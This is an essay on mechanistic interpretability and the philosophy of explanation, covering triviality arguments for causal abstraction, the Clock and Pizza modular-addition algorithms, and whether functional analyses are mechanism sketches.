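The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already raised a version of this problem. They argued that simple accounts of implementation make implementation trivial. On such an account, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states so that the sequences match. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a sequence of states. Someone could label the first state "comparing the first pair", the second "comparing the second pair" and the third "yes". By this account, the rock would have implemented the equality algorithm.

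The labels describe only what happened, not what output the rock would have given for a different pair or what would have happened if someone had changed its second state. In response to such arguments, David Chalmers required in 1996 that the system divide into parts whose causal relations match those of a formal machine.

The theorem is harder to dismiss than the rock argument because the match holds for all inputs and all the swaps the theorem covers, including those nobody carries out. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard it as a stronger triviality argument, which plausibly applies to all earlier causal accounts.

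The triviality comes from letting the translation decide what the parts are. The theorem also applies to Chalmers's account if he allows any variable to be a part, but not if the parts have to be separate regions of the system, because the new variables *p* and *q* each depend on the whole layer.

### Restrictions on the translation

Allowing only linear maps is the simplest remedy, and it works for M*. Suppose 0 and 1 are treated as ordinary numbers and a linear translation of D1 and D2 gives B1 its own new variable. If the base run has D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, swapping in B1's value from a source run with D1 = 1 and D2 = 0 has to raise D2 from 0 to 1. If the base run has D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, swapping in B1's value from a source run where both are 1 has to lower D2 from 1 to 0. In both cases, the source has the same D2 as the base and a D1 that is 1 higher, so a linear map shifts D2 by the same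 amount and can't raise it in one case and lower it in the other.

Linear maps also distinguished the two networks with known algorithms, and in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model their accuracy tracked the model's progress during training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear encoding, but say they cannot formally justify doing so. A researcher who allows only linear maps can't use the resulting matches to show that networks encode variables linearly. She also rules out the networks of Csordás and colleagues, which store information non-linearly.

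Linear maps can also mislead. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described cases in which changing a linear subspace of a layer's activations altered the network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the variable of interest. Wu and colleagues replied that this result may reflect how one evaluates the method, and that it depends on what one means by a cause.

A related suggestion is to accept flexible maps but penalize their complexity. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to match the 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm, which fits the idea that the model was coming to perform more of the computation itself, leaving less to the map. Sutter and colleagues warn that an earlier debate about "probes" never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some variable from a network's activations,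 and a complex one may memorize the answers. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity, but none became standard.

Some philosophers would instead allow only natural properties as realizers. The variable *p*, which encodes the number of the input in a single quantity, looks clearly unnatural. However, a rotated direction in a layer of 16 units doesn't look especially natural either. One could call it natural for a network because the units compute weighted sums anyway, but this is an argument for linear maps rather than an independent test of naturalness.

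Others would begin with what the network's states represent. If we already knew that some state stood for "the first two objects match", we could reject any translation that assigned B1 to a different state. But many philosophers think inner states get their content from their causal role. If so, we have to identify the network's variables before we can say what they represent, and we were relying on the translation to identify them. This approach therefore works only if content has some other source.

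### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard don't think implementation itself needs any of these restrictions. They are inclined to accept that M* implements the three-step algorithm under a suitable class of translations, and even that the translations in the theorem show genuine implementation. This is because they understand causal explanation in terms of control, and an experimenter can use the translation to find exactly what to do to the network to get each effect the algorithm predicts. They think people who deny that M* implements the algorithm are really noticing that the claim explains little.

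This is consistent, but the theorem's translations give control only once someone has written the lookup table, which requires knowing which answer the network gives for each activation pattern used. Someone with that knowledge could already produce any desired answer directly. The algorithm specifies which answers to aim for, but not how the network arrives at them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard expect a good explanation to predict behaviour beyond what has been observed. Researchers see only a sample of what a network does, they often want to know how further training will change it, and the task may have no exact boundary. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If she uses the three-step algorithm and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, she should also judge pairs of arrows correctly. If she fails, she may have been comparing only faces rather than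 judging sameness in general.

The same test works on networks. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another. For the random model, even complex maps now failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly, and the linear one did reasonably well. In their main discussion, they say only that the learned map fails on new names, but in their detailed results it fails only for the random model.

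Testing on new sentences alone had not been enough, because the earlier maps for random models also scored well on sentences outside their training data. Those sentences used familiar names, and a useful test has to change something the map could have memorized.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find variables in language models. They then predicted how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model might have to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, with the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Knowing whether the model used its existing procedure on the new case helped predict whether it would answer correctly.

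Prediction separates trained models from random ones, but it doesn't necessarily identify parts. M* answers every input exactly as the three-step algorithm does, so no new arrangement of circles and squares could reveal that D1 is idle. New kinds of object might reveal it, but only if we knew how the circuit would handle them.

### Requiring independent evidence of parts

One can also require evidence about the realizer that doesn't come from the search for a match. The small network's weights provide such evidence, because they show that the second hidden row receives H1 and H2 only through their sum, which indicates whether the first pair matches. One could discover this without knowing about B1. Inspecting M* in the same way shows that no rule uses D1.

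A requirement that each variable have its own units would be too strict. The trained equality network would fail it, since researchers found the network's comparisons only by rotating a whole layer. It would be odd to deny that this network compares pairs just because it doesn't keep each comparison in its own units.

A weaker requirement would treat the layer as the component and the comparisons as properties of it. Researchers would have to show that later layers respond to those properties in ordinary runs. They could check whether the layer's outgoing weights pick up the direction matched to B1, and whether differences along that direction predict the answer when nobody intervenes. The lookup table may well fail the first check, because nothing in the theorem requires the outgoing weights to pick up *p*. The trained network might pass both, in which case B1 and B2 would be two properties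 of one working part.

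## One network described by several algorithms, and one algorithm run by different mechanisms

Two researchers can test the same network and report different algorithms, even if both allow only simple translations. Both reports can be true if one algorithm is a less detailed version of the other. If the reports contradict each other about what the parts do, at least one is false.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of compatible descriptions from network training. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Adam is a form of gradient descent with its own rule for the size of each change. Running Adam also requires choosing a learning rate, a number that scales all the changes. "It runs gradient descent", "it runs Adam" and "it runs Adam with a learning rate of 0.001" can therefore all be true of the same program.

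The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in each update. Suppose one engineer says a program does this, and another says it uses only the latest gradient. Both claims are consistent with "it runs gradient descent", but they can't both be true of one program. The engineers could test this by checking whether resetting the averages halfway through training changes the next update. If they are describing two different programs, both may be right, and the programs run one abstract algorithm by different mechanisms.

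### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers have had a similar argument about modular addition, in which numbers return to 0 when they reach a fixed number called the modulus. A clock face has a modulus of 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda and colleagues studied one-layer transformers trained on this task in 2023, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Such a network learns a list of values, called an embedding, for each number. The embeddings placed the numbers around circles with three to eight different frequencies, so neighbouring numbers were further apart on some circles than on others. On each circle, the network seemed to add the angles of the two inputs. On a clock face, for example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Nanda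 and colleagues supported this reading by removing parts of the network.

The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so adding two angles requires multiplying the cosine and sine of one by those of the other. Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to attention, the part of a transformer that uses the input to adjust how much each position contributes.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock. They trained an ordinary one-layer transformer and one with constant attention, both with modulus 59. Both networks solved the task and placed the numbers on circles, but the network with constant attention appeared to use a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

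The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. The point halfway between 6 and 7 lies in the direction of 195°. Doubling either angle gives the direction of 1, the correct sum. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other because their halfway point is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

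A network gives each possible answer *c* a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair of inputs. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are further apart.

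Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Their "distance irrelevance" measure is near 0 when the correct answer's score depends heavily on the distance between the inputs, and higher when it doesn't. They also measured whether small changes to the first and second embeddings affect the scores in the same way. The effects should match in the Pizza, which uses only the average, but generally not in the Clock, where the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Finally, they deleted all but a few circles from the embeddings.

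| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two embeddings' effects | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle, the constant-attention network was right 32.8% of the time and always wrong at certain distances between the inputs. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Other networks mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the results switched quite sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

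"This network adds angles" and "this network averages positions" are rival claims about the constant-attention network, and the evidence favours averaging. But the averaging algorithm, the Pizza, is fairly abstract, because Zhong and colleagues define it by its pattern of scores rather than by a particular circuit. The circuits they found were also more complicated than their textbook version, so two Pizza networks could still differ in mechanism.

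### One template for both

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of running a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem gives conditions under which a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

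Each set in the approximate version contains numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Suppose the modulus is 7 and the correct answer is 0. A unit that follows a wave of frequency 1 centred on 0 is positive for 6, 0 and 1. With frequency 2, each step covers twice as much of the circle, so the unit is positive for 3, 0 and 4. Only 0 is in both sets, so it gets the highest total score. In the general template, the network uses a small number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and each frequency has units that pick out different sets.

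McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, including those of Zhong and colleagues. McCracken's team fitted simple waves to the units, replaced the units' activations with the fitted values and checked whether the networks still gave correct answers. In networks without attention, the replacement worked for every layer across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, it worked for the first layer, but fitting later layers also required waves that depend on the sum of the inputs.

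The replacements show that the wave description keeps what matters for the answers. They are weaker evidence for the sets of candidates because, according to McCracken and colleagues, any wave-like unit satisfies their theorem about such sets. The template could still fail, since networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, far above the template's logarithmic limit.

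The template does not specify whether a network multiplies coordinates or averages positions. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that one program runs with a list and another with a queue, and they write that networks can share the high-level structure "even when their lower-level mechanisms diverge". So the Clock and the Pizza still differ, but the template does not describe the difference.

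The template also describes more of the network than the Clock does. The earlier papers used "algorithm" for what the network does on one circle, whereas McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the entire network, which combines the results from several circles. In Craver's terms, the work done on one circle is a component of solving the task. Moving from the Clock to the template therefore leaves out detail and also goes from a part to the whole.

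### Whether trained networks use the Clock

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny the difference in mechanism. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice, which contradicts Zhong and colleagues on the ordinary transformers.

One piece of evidence comes from the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the first-layer units that shared a frequency and plotted their joint activations for every pair of inputs. Both networks gave a filled disc, as the Pizza should. The Clock should give a circle, because only the angle of the sum matters in it.

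They also trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which inputs activated each unit most. The distributions of these inputs differed by only 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, on a measure where 0 means the distributions are identical. Each kind of transformer differed by 0.17 to 0.21 from a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side.

They also prove that the Clock can't occur under certain conditions, one of which is that each first-layer unit adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. A Clock needs waves in *a* + *b*, so this condition already excludes it. The argument therefore depends on how well real units meet the condition. Most units do, but some first-layer units in the ordinary transformers also carry waves in *a* + *b*.

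Zhong and colleagues' measures still show a difference between the two kinds of transformer. On the measure of how similar the two embeddings' effects are, the two kinds are 0.775 apart, a gap that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label very strong. That gap is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the two are "very close to each other under all metrics", although neither measure classifies every network correctly. The shape of the activations also doesn't show what later parts of the network do with them. In the small equality network, for example, G3 tracked the first comparison perfectly without playing its role. The evidence suggests that the two kinds of transformer have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but not that their mechanisms are the same.

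The circles themselves are less controversial. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity across seven studies, including one by Zhong and colleagues. However, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments had circular embeddings.

Large language models may do modular addition in another way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) presents a causal model in which the language model Llama works out "six months after August" by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, then subtracting 12 to reach February. This differs from adding on a clock face, where the sum never reaches 14. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 machinery for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The paper also warns that talking about "the" addition circuit hides something important.

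### Several explanations that pass the same test

Researchers studying modular addition compared different networks, while Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations of a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, and it was small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations.

The researchers first tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations in every set of units. Each algorithm achieved perfect accuracy in several places. These matches needed no translation, whereas the earlier theorem that any algorithm can fit a network relied on unrestricted translations. They then searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves. They found many, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations in terms of logic gates.

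Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and come from the same search strategy, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They accept that explanations at different levels of abstraction can coexist, and say they kept the search strategy the same to find real conflicts. Their definition still counts some explanations as incompatible when they don't really conflict, as the small equality network shows.

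For example, a one-step algorithm that goes straight from the inputs to the answer matches the whole first hidden row, because swapping all four units always produces the source's answer. The same is true of the whole second row. Both claims about where the algorithm is located are true because the rows are successive stages of one process. The three-step algorithm also matches the first row, and only adds detail to the one-step algorithm.

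Other algorithms differ only in their labels. If a 1 from either of the first two gates stands for "different" instead of "same", those gates become XOR and the last stays XNOR. This is formally a different algorithm, but anyone who says the network implements it is making the same claims about the network.

The small network gives all sixteen correct answers with both G3 and G4, with either one alone, or with neither, so at least four circuits produce the correct answers. These circuits are compatible if each is claimed only to be sufficient for those answers, but they conflict if each is supposed to list exactly the units that affect the output value, since G3 and G4 both affect it.

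Some descriptions also conflict. For example, the two maps for B1 differ only when an experimenter forces both H1 and H2 to 1, and at most one of them can be right about that state.

The number of explanations that pass is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers disagree about a mechanism. Finding out how many of the XOR network's explanations conflict with each other would require comparing them in this way. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the more pragmatic option of accepting several explanations, as long as each helps to predict or control the network.

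### Different algorithms for different inputs

A network might also follow one algorithm on some inputs and another on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied this possibility in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. They trained it further to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and it answered all 1,000 inputs correctly.

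Each algorithm has one inner variable, which holds a single number (X, Y or Z), the sum of two of them, or the total of all three. Distributed alignment search, run on every layer, found X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4. By layer 11, it found only the total. In between, every algorithm except the one for the total matched the network only partly. Of the three sums of two numbers, X + Y matched best, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so Z isn't yet available when it processes Y.

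The algorithm for the total matched the network perfectly in every layer, but we learn nothing from it about intermediate steps, and Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger call it trivial. They then combined algorithms by assigning each input either to an algorithm with a more informative variable or to the trivial one. A combination's strength is the share of inputs it assigns to nontrivial algorithms, and its faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy.

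Faithfulness trades off against strength. Leaving every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Strength is highest when every input is assigned to an informative algorithm, but more swaps then fail. In layer 7, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the researchers required high faithfulness.

They found the same pattern on a second task with 64 inputs, which was to compute the truth value of expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". One algorithm works from the inside out, and another first rewrites the expression as "X or not Y". At 100% faithfulness, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80% faithfulness, every algorithm covered all the inputs, so combining them no longer helped.

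The procedure groups inputs by how well swaps among them work, and then scores swaps within each group. A high score therefore doesn't show that the groups correspond to any difference that someone could have described in advance. The evidence would be stronger if a simple rule, such as "X is at most 3", predicted which algorithm fits a new input.

The network may also use the same algorithm for inputs that look different in layer 7. Pîslar and colleagues describe the network as being in different computational states, and by layer 7 it may have got further with some sums than with others. If so, inputs whose X and Y are still separate in layer 7 should fit the algorithm for X + Y in a later layer.

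A match for X + Y also doesn't show that the network has added the two numbers. Take 2 + 5 + 1 as the base and 6 + 3 + 4 as the source. Replacing the base's X + Y with the source's should give 9 + 1 = 10. But a layer that still stores X and Y separately also gives 10 if the swap copies both. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter also has to swap X alone. If the answer becomes 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, the layer still keeps X separate. It is then true both that the layer holds X and Y and that it holds enough to determine X + Y, and the second description is more abstract.

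### Interventions that separate the two disagreements

Researchers can first check, without testing the network, whether one algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the other. If it is, both predict the same result for every intervention that the more abstract one covers, so swapping its variables can't distinguish them. The only open question is whether the other algorithm's extra detail is true of the network, and answering it requires an intervention on that detail, like the swap of X alone.

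If neither algorithm is an abstraction of the other, researchers need an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different results. For the Clock and the Pizza, they could keep one circle, take 6 + 7 as the base and 10 + 3 as the source, and replace the attention stage's output on the base with its output on the source. Both sums are 1, so the Clock predicts no change, but the Pizza predicts that the score of the correct answer falls from 0.97 to 0.26. The general template predicts the same answer either way, so it can be true of both networks even if this swap reveals different mechanisms.

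Researchers could also disable something that only one algorithm needs. The Clock depends on attention that varies with the input. If they fixed the attention of an ordinary transformer at its average values and the answers stayed correct, the network would not need the Clock. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because fixing the attention might also disrupt later layers that had adapted to varying attention.

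An experimenter can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers on one task by moving an intermediate value into another task. Suppose she takes the sum that Llama computes for "six months after August" and inserts it while the model is doing ordinary addition. If the model computes 14 and only later subtracts 12, it should answer 14. If it adds the numbers on a circle of twelve months, 14 and 2 are the same point, so the inserted value can't make it answer 14 rather than 2.

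## Whether the result is a functional analysis or a mechanistic explanation

Suppose swaps have ruled out every description of the small equality network except the three-step algorithm. Researchers may still disagree about whether the algorithm explains how the network works. Psychologists explain many abilities in the same way, and philosophers have long argued about whether such explanations can stand alone or need a description of the brain's parts.

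### Cummins's functional analysis

The philosopher Robert Cummins set out functional analysis in 1983 as a way to explain a complex capacity in terms of simpler ones. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, stresses that these simpler capacities belong to the whole system, not to its parts.

One of Cummins's examples is an afterimage, the patch people still see after looking at a bright light. If someone sees it against a wall and walks towards the wall, the patch seems to shrink. Cummins explains this with a short program, which he describes without mentioning neurons. The program checks whether an object is in view, finds its distance and the size of its image on the retina, and computes its apparent size from the two. The afterimage covers the same area of the retina at any distance, so the program computes a smaller size when the wall is closer.

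A functional analysis can still be wrong. If a teacher says a child can divide because the child can copy numbers, multiply and add, Cummins wants separate evidence that the child has those abilities. Similarly, a grammar may predict which sentences people accept, but it doesn't explain their ability to speak unless they use that grammar.

According to the received view, functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are distinct and independent kinds of explanation. *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs* (Barberis 2013) points out that distinctness and independence are separate claims. Piccinini and Craver hold that independence requires distinctness, so they attack independence by arguing that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of explanation. They still leave psychologists free to choose their own phenomena, experiments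 and concepts.

### Piccinini and Craver's argument

Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are incomplete mechanistic explanations. They distinguish three kinds of functional analysis, which *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* illustrates with everyday examples:

- A task analysis divides a capacity into simpler ones. Following a recipe takes the ability to read and the ability to recognize the ingredients.
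- An analysis by internal states explains behaviour by states that it identifies by their roles. A woman waved because she wanted to greet Yosra and believed that Yosra would see her.
- An analysis by boxes and arrows divides a system into components but describes only what they do. In a diagram of face recognition, one box might store the faces that a person has seen before, and arrows would show where the information goes next.

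The equality algorithm can be described in any of these forms. "It compares each pair, then compares the results" is a task analysis. "It answered yes because it had registered a match in both pairs" appeals to internal states. A diagram with a box for each comparison is a box-and-arrow analysis.

Piccinini and Craver's argument is short:

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
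2. A functional analysis is a mechanism sketch.
3. A mechanism sketch is an incomplete mechanistic explanation.
4. So psychological explanations are mechanistic.

The second premise needs the most support, and they defend it for each kind of analysis. They argue that if a step in a task analysis is a genuine part of the explanation and not an arbitrary slice of the capacity, some component or arrangement of components must carry it out. They also argue that internal states must be states of the system's components, since otherwise we couldn't tell an explanation from a model that only predicts behaviour. For box-and-arrow diagrams, they say that looking for real components leads to better descriptions than accepting any diagram that fits the behaviour.

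They conclude that each kind of analysis either describes a mechanism incompletely or explains nothing. An incomplete description becomes a mechanistic explanation once scientists add the missing structural information, such as which parts perform the functions, where they are and how they connect. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about a draft of the paper, Piccinini presents this as a way to unify the sciences of the mind.

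For example, "something lets blood out of the heart and stops it flowing back" identifies a valve only by its function. A cardiologist completes the description by adding the valve's structure. The original description remains true and is now part of a mechanistic explanation.

### Sketches, schemas and how-possibly models

Craver ranks models of mechanisms by how complete they are. A sketch describes some parts, activities or organization but leaves gaps. Filler terms such as "process" or "regulate" may hide these gaps by naming a job without explaining how it is done. A schema has fewer gaps but still omits some detail. An ideally complete model includes everything relevant to the phenomenon. Craver admits that few models, if any, are ideally complete, and that such a model would be too unwieldy to be useful.

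He also distinguishes how-possibly models, which are guesses about what might produce a phenomenon, from how-actually models, which describe the real parts and activities. How-plausibly models fall in between. Weiskopf argues that this ranking concerns evidence, since a guess can turn out to be correct. A model moves along the ranking as researchers gather support for it, even if they add no detail.

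The two rankings can therefore differ. Someone could draw a full wiring diagram, with every weight, for a network that counts squares and answers yes when the count is even. That diagram would be a detailed but false account of the small equality network. The claim "H1 and H2 record whether the first pair matches" leaves out nearly everything about the equality network, but the swaps support it well.

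Weiskopf also thinks that the ranking from sketches to complete models mixes two kinds of failure. A model can omit detail and still be correct, as when a neuroscientist divides the hippocampus into three regions and ignores its cell types. Adding detail makes such a model more complete. But a model that includes parts that don't exist, or leaves out parts that matter, needs to be corrected.

### The equality algorithm in three stages

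Suppose a researcher has seen only the sixteen correct answers and proposes the three-step algorithm. She has specified three comparisons and what each passes on, but not which parts of the network make them. Nor do the answers show that the network makes these comparisons, because counting squares would give the same answers. At this stage, the algorithm is a how-possibly model. It is also a mechanism sketch if she means it as a partial description of whatever parts of the network produce the answers.

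She then aligns B1 with H1 and H2, and B2 with H3 and H4, and every swap succeeds. Now she can say which units carry each result. She also learns that the network makes the two comparisons at the same stage, because both pairs of units are in the first hidden row, whereas the written algorithm puts the first comparison before the second.

With the alignment, the explanation is much closer to a how-actually model, but it is still a sketch. "Compare" is a filler term until she explains how two units compare two objects. She also hasn't described the second hidden row, which has no counterpart in the algorithm, or what each unit contributes by itself.

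At the third stage, she adds the weights and the unmapped units, so she can say how H1 and H2 detect a difference and how the second hidden row turns the sums *s* and *t* into an answer. She can now predict the effects of changes that the alignment doesn't cover. For example, if she disables G2, the network will wrongly answer yes to the four inputs in which only the first pair matches, but will still answer the other twelve correctly.

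She can even predict a mistake in the intact network. Suppose objects can have numbers up to 200, and the input is 200, 0, 1, 0. Both pairs mismatch, so the algorithm's answer is yes. But *s* is 200 and *t* is 1, so

$$Y = 199 - 0.99 \times 201 = 0.01,$$

and the network answers no. It would have been right if the first object had been 199, because Y would then be 198 − 198 = 0. The error comes from the factor 0.99, which neither the algorithm nor the alignment mentions.

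| Stage | What the researcher has specified | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Three comparisons and what each passes on | The parts that make them, and evidence that the network makes them |
| Algorithm with a verified alignment | The units that carry B1 and B2, and the stage at which they act | How those units compare objects, what each contributes, and the second hidden row |
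| Alignment with weights and unmapped units | Every unit's rule and connections | The hardware |

On Piccinini and Craver's account, the alignment alone is therefore a well-supported mechanism sketch, and the third stage turns it into a mechanistic explanation. This assumes that weights and connections count as structure. Someone who counts only physical properties as structure would still ask about the chip, though Piccinini's own theory of computation suggests a reply.

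### Models whose elements match no part

Weiskopf denies that every functional explanation is a sketch. He discusses psychological models that have components and describe causes, but whose components need not correspond to parts of the brain.

One of them, called JIM, recognizes objects by breaking them into simple solid shapes such as blocks and cones. It has seven layers, from detecting edges to naming the object. It keeps track of which features belong together by having some of its cells fire at the same time. Its designers, Hummel and Biederman, linked these cells with connections of effectively infinite speed, though they knew this assumption was false. Weiskopf calls such elements fictions and notes that the designers expected to keep them in later versions.

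Other models represent something spread out as one thing. In a model of how people understand sentences, "activation" is a single limited quantity. In the brain it corresponds to a mixture of neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and connections between cells. Another model uses "gates" to adjust how much attention each feature gets when it sorts objects into categories. These gates may have no location in the brain and may only describe an effect that attention has on the result.

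Weiskopf accepts that some of these models may be sketches, but he thinks that further detail in others would only add more functional elements of the same sort. Stuart Glennan, another philosopher of mechanisms, had argued in 2005 that cognitive models are mechanistic and allowed that their parts can be widely distributed. Weiskopf answers that allowing such parts leaves the word "mechanism" without meaning. He thinks that real parts should be spatially organized, as a heart's valves and chambers must be for it to beat.

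Much of this objection depends on how little psychologists can observe. Researchers can list every connection in a neural network, so they don't have to invent one to make a model work. Weiskopf's examples of fictions therefore give the objection little support here. His other examples don't apply to the small equality network, because each comparison has its own pair of units.

They apply better to the trained network in which researchers found the comparisons by rotating a layer. Both comparisons can depend on the same 16 units, and inspecting those units more closely won't reveal a separate location for each. Weiskopf grants that the units of such networks are mechanical parts, but says that a functional model captures a pattern these parts realize. We can accept this and still treat the match as a sketch of what the layer does, if we give up reading the algorithm's variables as a list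 of parts.

Weiskopf returns to the subject in *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020), arguing that psychology and neuroscience are hard to integrate because they use different basic concepts, explain different experimental results and test their models with different methods. This gap is much smaller in research on neural networks, where a single swap tests the algorithm and also provides evidence about the units, and the same people usually study both.

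### Explaining from behaviour alone

According to the paper on the distinctness question, Barrett and several other critics argue that functional analyses can be explanatory without evidence about the brain. Behaviour can sometimes distinguish between programs that give the same answers. For example, a machine that multiplies by repeated addition should slow down as the number of additions grows, while one that uses the method children learn at school should show a different pattern of timing. Barrett considers a machine built to copy another's timing, but thinks a suitable task could disrupt the copying and reveal it.

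*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) discusses a real example in detail, an experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. He showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, a single number, and asked whether it had been on the list. They took equally long to answer either way. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they should have been faster when the number was on the list. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro holds that this account explains the response times without any description of neurons.

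A reader commenting on Piccinini's blog post made a similar point about puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The reader wrote that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account of how people solve them was about 90% accurate, which would be a striking accident if the account explained nothing. But the reader added that a pure task analysis explains only the subtasks, their order and the result.

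Timing is less useful for the small equality network, because it performs the same calculations for every input. Testing it with new objects is more useful. Suppose a triangle is represented by 2 and the input is a circle, a triangle and two circles. There are no squares, so a network that counted squares would output yes. The small network has *s* = 2 and *t* = 0, which gives Y = 0.02, and it correctly outputs no, so its behaviour alone rules out the rival explanation that it counts squares.

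Barrett's claim that behaviour can support a functional analysis therefore holds for networks too. But his argument gives network researchers less reason to stop at one, since they can test the inner steps directly. Full access to the network also doesn't settle whether the algorithm was already an explanation before they looked inside. If someone asks only why the network answered yes rather than no to 1, 0, 1, 0, "both pairs mismatch" is a good answer, even if the weights are also available.

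### Generality and precision

Barberis objects to a different part of Piccinini and Craver's view, their preference for explanations with more mechanistic detail. Modellers usually want a model to be both general and precise, but he argues that they can't increase generality and precision at once. A more precise description fits only some of the possible systems that a vaguer one fits. For example, "two units record whether the first pair matches" is true of more possible networks than a statement that also gives the weights.

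Barberis takes an example from Weiskopf. In the compound eye of a horseshoe crab, active light receptors inhibit their neighbours. The same happens in vertebrate eyes, though they have far more kinds of cells and a different arrangement of layers. This inhibition helps explain why people see light or dark bands where a gradient of brightness ends. A detailed model of the crab's eye would not show what the two kinds of eye have in common.

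He then presents mechanists with a dilemma. If they value generality, they can't treat a functional analysis as a poor explanation just because it leaves out structure. If they don't value generality, functional analysis serves aims that mechanistic explanation doesn't, so it isn't a kind of mechanistic explanation.

Mechanists can accept the first option. Barberis himself notes that Craver has praised abstract models. Craver compared detailed drawings of cells in the hippocampus with a textbook diagram of its circuit and a computational model of its regions. He held that each contributes something the others don't, and that the abstract ones reveal regularities you can't see in the detailed ones.

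This objection still applies when researchers can inspect every unit. The three-step algorithm is true of both the hand-built network and trained networks with quite different weights, and no amount of detail about one network describes the others. But the objection shows that a sketch can sometimes be the better explanation, not that it is a different kind of explanation from the account that completes it.

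### What researchers mean to describe

*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* accepts the idea behind the sketch argument but finds a gap in it. Piccinini and Craver argue that functional analyses without support from neuroscience fail to explain. At most, this shows that psychologists *should* give only mechanism sketches. Whether they already do so depends on their actual practice.

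According to the paper, whether the result is a functional analysis or a mechanism sketch depends on the researcher's intentions. A psychologist who draws a box labelled "face memory" has given a mechanism sketch if she intends the label to refer to some neural structure, even if she doesn't know which. Otherwise she has given a functional analysis, though the diagram may look identical. On this view, the claim that functional analyses are sketches amounts to the radical claim that nobody gives functional analyses of cognitive capacities.

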